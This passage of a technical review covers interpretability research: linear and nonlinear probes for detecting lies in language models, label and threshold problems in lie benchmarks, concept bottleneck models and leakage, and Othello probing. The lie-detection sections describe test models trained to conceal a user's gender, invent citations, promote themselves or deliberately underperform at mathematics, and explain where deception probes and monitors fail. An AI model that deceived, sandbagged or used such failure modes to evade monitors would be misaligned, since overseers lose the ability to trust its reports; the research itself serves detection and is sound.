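Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about training data in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained linear probes of Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements count as lies because they go against what the user expects.

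A single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. This is surprising because the probe had to rank true statements above false ones in the ordinary data and below them in the inverted data. In these data, "not a lie" is the XOR of "the statement is true" and "the user expects a false statement". If the activations were a sum of one part for truth and one for the prompt, no linear probe could rank both datasets correctly. The activations must therefore combine truth and the prompt in a form a linear probe can read.

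The inverted data also conflict with von Klinski and colleagues' labels. When a prompt demands falsehoods and the model states a truth, Ying and colleagues label the reply a lie, but von Klinski and colleagues label it honest. On such replies, a detector that scored 1 under one definition would score 0 under the other. Some apparent failures of lie detectors may therefore come from differing definitions of a lie.

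### A probe for each kind of deception

Many deception probes are trained on pairs in which the same statement appears once after an honest instruction and once after a dishonest one. The label depends only on the instruction. The statement contradicts the model's belief in both halves of a pair or in neither, so the training data contain no information about the relation in the lie table. Such a probe can detect lies only if the effect of a dishonest instruction resembles the effect of lying.

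*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) varied this recipe across 2,000 probes of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The paper left out each statement's last five tokens to keep the probes from learning whether it was true. For example, "The blue whale is the" stops before "largest" or "smallest". The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5 percent for the choice of facts and 2.7 percent for the choice among three layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, wording explained 71 percent.

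They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, evasion and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on a dataset in which models under pressure contradict facts they know. The generic probe scored 0.374 there, and one trained on "pressure" instructions scored 0.697. Because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probes after seeing the results, 0.797 is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the score on a new kind of lie. Their choice was not pure luck, since the targeted probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45 percent of the time, against 6 percent by chance.

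They also generated 16 new datasets, one for each kind of deception, to test whether an engineer could choose the right probe in advance. The matching probe beat the generic one in 12 cases and was among the top three in 8. It was almost perfect for evasion and forgery, but many other probes were too, which means that part of what the probes detect is common to several kinds of deception.

In one example, a prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing, willing to omit or play down information, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software faults before two fatal crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the generic probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies rates the same answer as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may treat a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would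 be another instance of the compliance confounder.

Targeted instructions did not help everywhere. *Did you lie?* tests a more varied set of instructions on 31 models prompted to lie about trivia. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, fell from 0.84 with the generic instructions to 0.81 with the more varied set. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for one Qwen model but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for a closely related one.

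### False denials of knowledge

A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. In its hardest dataset, the model has to say whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, for example about biosecurity, asked in a harmful context. The reply is a lie if the model denies knowledge it has shown elsewhere.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, counted the denials by Llama 3.3 70B. Of 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, and so do 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A detector that only checks for a denial therefore has an AUROC of

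1/2 + (125/139 − 135/2,000)/2 = 0.916

without looking at a single activation. The benchmark's own probe, which learned from honest and dishonest instructions, scored 0.12. A probe with the same training but activations from layer 40 instead of layer 20 scored 0.936. Yet it caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests. It ranked the lies above most honest replies in the dataset, but every lie fell below the threshold.

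Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried to fix the inversion with a more flexible probe. On Mistral Small's false denials, linear probes trained on other lies scored 0.13 to 0.14 at two depths. A quadratic probe, which also uses products of pairs of coordinates, scored 0.12 to 0.16. A linear probe trained on half of the false-denial dataset scored 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half. It used activations taken after a follow-up question about deception, where a probe trained on other lies scored at most 0.42. So the training data mattered far more than the quadratic terms. The high score doesn't prove that the probe detects lies, because it might have learned only to spot denials.

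To remove that shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues selected only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. Because the assertion is always the same, the lie table has only one column, in which the reply is a lie whenever the model knows the answer.

Several of their earlier detectors did poorly on these replies. One used the difference between the model's average activations when playing characters who deny what they know and when playing honest ones. Its balanced accuracy on the full dataset was 0.91, but only because honest denials are rare. It flagged 95 percent of the honest denials and 88 percent of the lies.

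### A direction for knowledge

Because the truth of a denial depends on what the model knows, Al Zami and colleagues looked for knowledge directly, without examples of lies. They used 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question, they wrote a denial into the model's reply, once in each of two wordings, which gave 240 activations. The knowledge direction is the average activation for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones. A reply's score is how far its activation extends along this direction. Both groups contain the same denials, so the difference in averages cannot come from the wording of the reply.

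A direction can score above 0.5 on such a test without detecting lies, because lies and honest denials answer different questions and many directions in activation space vary with the question. Al Zami and colleagues therefore scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies and reported the range of the middle 95 percent of scores. A direction has to score above that range to count as evidence.

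| Model | Lies and honest denials | Knowledge direction | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 and 112 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 494 and 729 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 and 128 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 and 85 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction works on Llama and Mistral, barely works on Qwen and fails on Gemma. The Gemma replies share only their opening sentence, and 34 lies are too few for a firm conclusion. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions did about as well, scoring 0.779 at the same layer.

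These results are consistent with the direction tracking a model's knowledge, but they don't establish that it does. The two groups of questions also differ in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95 percent of the time. On a second set with more closely matched questions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86 percent. That set gave almost the same direction and a score of 0.796 on Llama. The benchmark still tests a different kind of ignorance, because its honest denials concern questions that have answers the model lacks, while the direction was derived using questions whose answers nobody knows.

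The results were more erratic outside the identical sentences. On all of Llama's replies in the dataset, the direction scored 0.865, but only 0.349 after Al Zami and colleagues removed the part of it that responds to the wording of denials. They also tested the direction on models trained to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it. It scored 0.861 on Llama, slightly above the random range's upper limit of 0.824, but 0.440 on Mistral, where the limit was far higher at 0.765.

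Combining the knowledge direction with one based on personas did not produce a reliable detector either. In a public lie-detection competition, the combination would have ranked 16th out of 30 on the eight datasets that Al Zami and colleagues could test. Some of the leading entries had the suspect model assess its own transcript.

### Checking that the model believes otherwise

All of these scores depend on the labels being right. *Did you lie?* checked a Liars' Bench dataset in which Llama answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. An automated checker disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34 percent of the replies labeled as lies and 13 percent of those labeled as honest. If every disagreement meant that the label was wrong, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 1/2 + (0.66 − 0.13)/2, or about 0.77. The checker makes mistakes too, so this is a rough estimate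 of how much bad labels could affect the scores.

Another problem is that models trained to lie may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may learn to say it as a reflex, with no belief involved. It isn't lying in either case, so a lie detector should not flag it. *Did you lie?* reviews seven families of such test models and finds limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they deny.

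The team therefore built 13 new test models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the team kept only replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender. Others secretly promote themselves, invent citations or deliberately do badly at mathematics in English.

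A model could also have learned to write such reasoning without holding the belief, so the team looked for effects in new tasks. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model trained to believe its user is female chose the feminine "allée". The gender models acted on the hidden belief in 60 percent of new cases for one version of Qwen and 78 percent for the other, compared with 49 percent for an earlier model trained similarly for a male user. On 94 percent of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

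The table compares three detectors on these models and on ordinary models with prompts to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe of the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

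The third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" rather than activations. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, which the team again set to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers. The two probes still rank lies above honest replies fairly often, so part of their collapse in accuracy comes from thresholds that no longer fit. When the team repeated a well-known experiment that had reported catching 96 percent of role-play lies, they also found a discrepancy in how the original code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73 percent.

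An ordinary Qwen model, prompted to conceal the user's gender, served as a control to separate the effect of training from the effect of the task. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on this model, so its poor result on the trained versions probably comes from the training. The other two detectors were at chance even on the prompted model, which suggests that they fail on this kind of lie whether a model is trained or prompted to tell it.

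A fourth detector, a separate language model that reads the whole transcript, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. But it could read the reasoning, and the team had selected replies in which the reasoning revealed the belief. On ordinary models prompted to lie, the same method scored 0.95 or more for many that write out their reasoning and 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B.

This bias is hard to avoid. To prove that a test model is lying, researchers must first show what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. So they can only test detectors on lies that some other method can expose.

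## Concept bottleneck models and links between concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes named concepts before it computes its answer, so an overseer can read them without training a probe. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced the design, written f(g(x)). The first stage, g, turns an input x, such as a knee X-ray, into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs". The second stage, f, predicts the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those scores alone. Developers can train the two stages separately or together. On X-rays and bird photographs, these models made about as many errors as ordinary networks.

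### Correcting one concept

The first stage usually gives each concept its own probability. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, points out that the standard design then treats the concepts as independent given the image:

P(c₁, …, c_C | x) = P(c₁ | x) × … × P(c_C | x)

Concepts can still be correlated across a dataset, because photographs that show a black crown often show a black throat too. The assumption matters when a single photograph leaves doubt. Suppose a branch hides a bird's head, and the model gives a black crown and a black throat a 50 percent probability each. A user who knows the bird corrects "black crown" to yes, but the standard model leaves the throat at 50 percent despite the correlation. An overseer might infer that the model has learned that crowns and throats are unrelated, when its design prevents a correction to one concept from changing another.

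### When the answer is an XOR

Suppose the inputs are photographs showing both staircase switches, the concepts are "top switch up" and "bottom switch up", and the answer is whether the lamp is on. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rule as a benchmark, with pairs of numbers instead of photographs.

The second stage is usually linear, so that users can see how much each concept contributes. A "hard" model passes it only a yes or no for each concept. A linear layer can then get at most three of the four cases right, as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) proves with four inequalities. An overseer who saw correct concepts and wrong answers might wrongly conclude that the list is missing a concept.

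A "soft" model passes on the probabilities themselves, which gives it a way around the problem. For example, joint training could produce these scores:

| Top switch up | Bottom switch up | Lamp on | Top score | Bottom score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

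Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so both concepts have perfect accuracy. The lamp is on exactly when the sum exceeds 1.25, so the linear layer also predicts the lamp perfectly. But an overseer would misread a score of 0.45 for the top switch as doubt about that switch, when in this model it indicates that the switch is down and the lamp is on.

Corrections then make the predictions worse. If both switches are up and a user changes both scores from 0.55 to 1, the sum rises to 2 and the model wrongly predicts that the lamp is on. If users corrected both concepts in every photograph, accuracy would fall from 100 to 25 percent.

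### Measuring leakage

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the answer, or about other concepts, beyond what the true concepts carry. It can happen even if the first stage is trained without the answers. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a small example with three concepts. A model that used the true concepts got 74.5 percent of answers right, while one that used soft scores from a separately trained first stage got 95.9 percent, because the scores kept details of the input that the yes/no labels discard.

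Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures. Let cᵢ be a true concept, ĉᵢ its score and y the answer, and let I stand for mutual information and H for entropy. Then

concept–task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

interconcept leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

In the staircase example, neither switch alone carries any information about the lamp. But the top score has a different value in each row, so it determines both the lamp and the bottom score. Both measures therefore equal 1, their maximum.

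Parisini and colleagues check these measures against an intervention score. This is the best accuracy the second stage can reach when trained on true concepts, minus the model's accuracy after a user corrects every concept. For the staircase it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In one test with images of coloured shapes, two models had perfect accuracy on concepts and answers, but their intervention scores were 0 and 0.674. Across eight tests, the correlation with the intervention score was 0.49 to 0.84 for concept–task leakage and 0.41 to 0.86 for interconcept leakage.

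They also added nonlinear terms to the rules that generated the answers in three synthetic datasets, to test whether a linear second stage encourages leakage. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. But the results for one of the three rules are weak evidence, because the rule as printed reduces to "the third concept and at least one of the other two". A linear layer can represent that rule, so something else must explain why the linear layer reached only 69 percent on it.

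Hard models whose stages were trained separately had leakage close to zero. These measurements contradict the claim by Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, that hard concepts leak more than soft ones.

Both leakage measures are pairwise, so they can miss leakage encoded with XOR. Suppose a model needs to know whether a cancer has spread, which is not on its list of concepts and is true of half the patients. The first stage could shift one concept's score slightly according to an irrelevant image detail that is present half the time. It could then shift a second concept's score according to the XOR of that detail and the spread of the cancer. Neither shift alone reveals whether the cancer has spread, and the two shifts are independent, so both measures are zero. A nonlinear second stage could still recover that information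 by combining the two scores. Parisini and colleagues expect such higher-order leakage to matter less in general. They tested an existing measure designed to catch it, but the measure was high even for hard models.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, meaning that the image still carries information about the answer once the concepts are known. Real lists often omit something important, but the staircase list is complete, so leakage there only compensates for a weak second stage.

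The main experiment used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A non-leaky model identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3 percent and predicted the 22 concepts almost as well as the non-leaky model. Correcting its concepts raised its accuracy further, because its training also penalised wrong answers made with every concept set to its true value.

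Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the concept list lacks, and if the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the representation that a correction changes. The second condition excludes the staircase scores, where a correction destroys the information about the lamp.

Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species as evidence that the leaky model uses concepts normally. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of the five with the non-leaky model, about as many as two non-leaky models shared with each other. But this comparison doesn't measure how much the unnamed values contribute, since 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. An overseer could mistake a partial explanation for a complete one.

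Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its answers with an incomplete list of concepts. That is true of explaining why a bird belongs to a species, but a hard model's own answer follows entirely from the listed concepts, even when it is wrong. The choice of model depends on whether the overseer needs a more accurate answer or a complete account of how the model reached it. Parisini and colleagues worry most about medicine, where a doctor who corrects a tumour's grade might unknowingly also change the model's hidden information about whether the cancer has spread.

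Concept embedding models make a similar trade-off. They represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", mixed according to the concept's probability. Correcting a concept selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors are computed from the image, so they can carry other information that remains after the correction. Parisini and colleagues cite a test in which removing up to 90 percent of the bird concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. The displayed concept probabilities are therefore a poor guide to what determines the answer.

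### Gaussian scores

Stochastic concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2024, let a correction to one concept affect the others. They draw the scores for each image from a Gaussian distribution with means μ and a covariance matrix Σ, then convert each score into a probability with an increasing function. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the rule for updating the other scores. When a user corrects concept i and its score becomes z, the rule gives

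new mean of score j = μⱼ + (Σᵢⱼ / Σᵢᵢ)(z − μᵢ)

Suppose the scores for a black crown and a black throat both have mean 0 and variance 4, and their covariance is 2. Setting the crown's score to 3 raises the throat's mean score to 1.5.

This is a pairwise model. The Gaussian density depends on the scores η only through the expression

(η − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (η − μ)

which contains products of at most two scores. If every covariance is zero, no products of different scores remain, and the density splits into a separate factor for each score. The scores are then fully independent, and so are the concepts. Moreover, because the function that turns scores into probabilities is increasing, two concepts are uncorrelated given the image only if their scores have zero covariance. A Gaussian model in which no pair of concepts is correlated must therefore treat them all as independent. Gaussian scores can produce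 three-way interactions among yes/no concepts, but the means and covariances fix those interactions completely.

Suppose "lamp on" is a third concept and a photograph is too blurred to show the switches or the lamp. The correct distribution is the lamp table. The only Gaussian model that matches its averages and zero correlations treats the three concepts as independent coin flips. If a user reports that both switches are up, the model's probability that the lamp is on stays at 50 percent, although the lamp is certainly off. An overseer who saw zeros in the covariance matrix would wrongly conclude that the switches have nothing to do with the lamp. The problem disappears with clear photographs, because the network can compute different means for each image.

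Marcou and colleagues add unnamed variables to the Gaussian, 20 by default, to make up for missing concepts. A correction changes these variables too. An overseer can see that correcting the crown changed one of them, but not what the change represents.

### Graphs of concept pairs

In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead learn a table with one weight for each pair of concepts and use it for every image. The model adds up the neighbours' scores, weighted by the table, to update each concept's score, then applies a nonlinear function. It usually does this for three rounds, each with its own weights, so a correction to one concept spreads along the links to others. On CUB, adding the graph to a standard model raised species accuracy from 78.5 to 80.0 percent but lowered the AUROC for concepts from 0.704 to 0.683.

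Good accuracy is weak evidence that the learned links are the right ones. When Xu and colleagues replaced the learned graph with 50 concept pairs suggested by ChatGPT, accuracy was 77.7 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for the learned graph. The graph may also omit part of the computation, because repeated nonlinear updates can combine several concepts in ways that no single link shows. Xu and colleagues leave structures beyond pairwise interactions to future work.

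### Latent classes

Park's model replaces the Gaussian with a set of K latent classes, each a typical combination of concepts that the model learns without labels. Within a class the concepts are independent, but mixing the classes makes them dependent:

P(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) × P(c₁ | k, x) × … × P(c_C | k, x)

Here πₖ(x) is the probability that image x belongs to class k. With enough classes, such a mixture can represent any joint distribution of yes/no concepts.

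Four classes are enough for the lamp, one for each row of the table. For the blurred photograph, each class has a weight of 1/4. When the user reports that the top switch is up, two classes remain, and the probability that the lamp is on is still 50 percent. When the user adds that the bottom switch is up, only one class remains, and in that class the lamp is off. In general, a correction multiplies each class's weight by the probability that the class gives to the reported value, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This update is exact, whereas the Gaussian model has to approximate it.

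The number of classes needed can be large, however, because each combination that the XOR rule permits needs its own class. A class that left any concept uncertain would allow combinations that violate the rule. An XOR relation among nine concepts would need 256 classes, and Park tried at most 200.

An overseer would be wrong to treat a class as a species or as a cause of the concepts. One class grouped several blackbird species with a crow and a groove-billed ani, which belong to different families but are all black.

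### Results on birds

Park compared the designs on CUB with all 112 concepts. Joint misfit is the average −log P of the complete set of true concepts, so lower is better.

| Model | Joint misfit | Species accuracy | After five corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent concepts | 16.63 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Gaussian, covariances predicted for each image | 9.17 | 69.9% | 87.5% |
| Latent classes | 1.21 | 72.4% | 96.9% |

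The latent class model assigns the complete set of true concepts a geometric mean probability of about 30 percent. The Gaussian model assigns it about 1 in 10,000, and the independent model about 1 in 17 million.

These gains don't measure how much higher-order interactions matter. Park calculates the latent class model's likelihood exactly but has to estimate the Gaussian model's by sampling, which on average makes the Gaussian model's misfit look larger than it is. The Gaussian model also chooses a single value for each corrected score, and Park blames this shortcut for drops in that model's accuracy after the first few corrections on two other image collections.

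The bird data also suit latent classes unusually well. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that this version of CUB assigns each species a fixed profile of concepts. The 112 concepts therefore occur in at most 200 combinations, and a model with 200 classes could give each combination its own class. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the misfit fell only from 37.3 to 33.2, and accuracy rose from 70.9 to 71.5 percent.

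Another comparison suggests that modeling interactions beyond pairs isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy. Autoregressive models predict each concept from the image and the concepts before it. They have an exact likelihood and can in principle represent higher-order interactions, but their reported accuracy on the birds was 69.2 percent, slightly below the Gaussian model's.

Park also reduced the number of latent classes to one on CIFAR-10, which makes the concepts independent. Misfit rose from 36.3 with ten classes to 44.0. This shows that dependence among concepts matters, but not whether pairwise dependence would have been enough. To find out, researchers would have to compare the latent-class model with a pairwise model, using equally exact methods to fit and correct both.

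Latent classes also leave the second stage unchanged. Park's final layer is still linear, so the model can fail even on a clear photograph of both switches if the lamp is the answer instead of a concept. This matters little for the birds, since Parisini and colleagues found that a linear layer given the true concepts was almost perfect. They advise developers to first train several second stages on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If only the more flexible ones succeed, the linear layer is the problem. If none do, the list of concepts is probably incomplete.

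## Nonlinear probes and interventions on activations

A linear probe cannot multiply two coordinates, so a more flexible probe may recover relations that a linear one misses. But the flexible probe may do the multiplication itself, in which case its success doesn't show that the network computed the relation. The best-known example is a network that learned the board game Othello.

### The Othello board

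Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from the move lists of 20 million random games. The training data included neither the rules nor the board. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. When they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02 percent, so the network had not just memorised games.

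They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer neural network | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

To test whether the network used this representation, they adjusted its activations until the two-layer probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

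A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with labels for whether each disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6 percent accurate, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75 percent. The table shows how the two sets of labels are related.

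| White's turn | Disc is mine | Disc is black |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

Colour is the XOR of ownership and turn, so it has the same structure as the staircase lamp. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that detected every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest at random would be right about 75 percent of the time. The linear probes had apparently learned which squares were occupied and almost nothing about colour. The interaction arose because the analysts chose to probe for colour rather than ownership. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that working out the legal moves requires only knowing which discs are the player's own.

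The two-layer probe could have computed colour by taking the XOR of ownership and the turn. The comparison with an untrained network showed that the probe couldn't reconstruct the board from the moves by itself. But the comparison couldn't reveal whether the probe was computing the XOR, because an untrained network hasn't computed who owns each disc.

The editing experiment also could not show whether the network combines colour with the turn. Nanda and colleagues changed discs from "theirs" to "mine" by adding a direction to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position. But the turn is fixed within any one position, so changing a disc's colour and changing its owner are the same edit. Changing only the network's representation of the turn could test this, since the predicted moves should change if the network combines colour with the turn but not if it relies on ownership.

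The Othello results also count against the strongest form of Marks's hypothesis, that any two linearly readable features have a linearly readable XOR. Some of the network's attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the sequence, attend only to every other move. This suggests that the network tracks whose turn it is, yet linear probes could barely read colour.

A successful edit doesn't show that the network uses only that feature. Nanda and colleagues found that late in an Othello game, the network often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where they could read the whole board correctly. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves as expected, so it may use that representation alongside a simpler method. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar board features in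 seven language models trained on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

The choice of variable may matter for geography too. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) predicted the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models, and nonlinear probes were consistently more accurate than linear ones. But longitude jumps from 180 degrees east to 180 degrees west at one line on the globe, so part of the nonlinearity may come from the coordinates. Edits to the activations that made the encoded locations more accurate improved the models' predictions of words such as a city's country, and edits in the other direction made those predictions worse.

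### Probes that multiply coordinates

A quadratic probe adds a weight for each product of two coordinates:

score = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ

If h₁ and h₂ record the two staircase switches as +1 or −1, the score −h₁h₂ identifies every case in which the lamp is on. A quadratic probe is a linear probe on the original coordinates plus the products of two coordinates, so the covariance theorem also applies to it. It can beat a constant guess only if the classes differ in the average of some coordinate or product. If a network stores three features separately, their XOR requires the product h₁h₂h₃, which a quadratic probe doesn't include.

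The number of products grows quickly. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million products of two different coordinates and 11.4 billion products of three. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid this cost by taking powers of weighted sums, since for example

h₁h₂ = [(h₁ + h₂)² − (h₁ − h₂)²] / 4

Their polynomial probe uses 64 weighted sums for each power from the second to the fifth. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 5,376 coordinates, the probe needs about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for a linear probe, but 64 sums can't represent every combination of products. Training adds one power at a time and keeps the lower ones frozen, so a monitor can start with an ordinary linear probe and calculate the higher terms only when that probe's result is uncertain.

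The probes were trained to detect harmful prompts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The neural network has about as many parameters as the polynomial.

| Model | Linear | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
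| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

A linear probe can therefore read most of what any of these probes detect. The polynomial probe's advantage was larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, it was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information. On a separate collection of user prompts, its F1 score was 57.7, compared with 46.3 for the linear probe, partly because it raised fewer false alarms.

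A network can also store products in a form that a linear probe can read. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, approximate activations as sums of products of two vectors, one for an item (such as "actor") and one for its role (such as "subject of the sentence"). If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can recover the item in each role. In small networks that copy or reverse number sequences, they replaced the activations with this approximation, and the output was still correct 99.97 percent of the time. In larger language models reading simple sentences, the approximation captured at least 60 percent of the variance.

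### Comparisons from 2026

Flexible probes have more room to improve on linear ones when the label is itself an XOR. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to tell whether the added word correctly described the answer. All four combinations were equally common, so neither the answer's correctness nor the added word predicted the label by itself. The table shows AUROCs on new questions.

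| Model | Best linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.711 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.610 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.632 | 0.732 |

The linear scores are above chance, which suggests that the models partly compute the match themselves. The neural network may score higher either because the models store more information about the match in a nonlinear form, or because the probe itself combines correctness with the added word, like the two-layer probe in Othello. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has computed, though perhaps not to an engineer who only wants to catch wrong answers.

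The neural-network probes also did best in five of six tests on other question collections. In the sixth, the neural network scored 0.573, while a linear probe based on the difference between class averages scored 0.672. A probe that predicted correctness directly from the end of the answer did better on new trivia questions for two of the three models, but it transferred less well in five of the six tests. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that it relied on shortcuts such as answer length, which their balanced labels rule out. The two designs also use different tokens, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

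For ordinary labels, whether a linear probe or a neural network does better often depends on the amount of training data. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares probes for mathematical concepts and misconceptions. With 565 examples, the neural network had a lower F1 score than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384 examples, it had a higher score in all 12, but by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. *MedProb* (2026) probes models that answer questions about medical images. One neural network there matched the linear probe's accuracy of about 81 percent but had a lower F1 score, 0.713 compared with 0.823. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which tests hallucination probes on mixed Hindi and English, finds that neural networks rarely helped much and sometimes did far worse when data were scarce.

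More flexibility doesn't repair misleading training data either, as Moustafa and colleagues' quadratic probes for false denials of knowledge showed.

### Checking whether the probe did the work

The input to a network already contains everything the network could compute from it, so if an early layer preserves the input, a powerful enough probe can calculate the answer itself. In the forecasting network described in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), the first step turns each run of 16 measurements into a vector without losing information. Neural-network probes for properties such as the variance of the run already reached their best performance at this step, because they could recover the measurements and apply the formula themselves. Linear probes improved only later in the network. They better indicated what the network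 could use, because its final forecast is a weighted sum of the activations.

One check is to give the same probe a simpler input. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) does this with CLIP's text encoder and descriptions of where objects are. A neural-network probe scored 0.214 on an early layer and 0.218 on a plain list of the words in each description, so the early layer had added nothing that this probe could use. Testing the probe on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did, serves a similar purpose.

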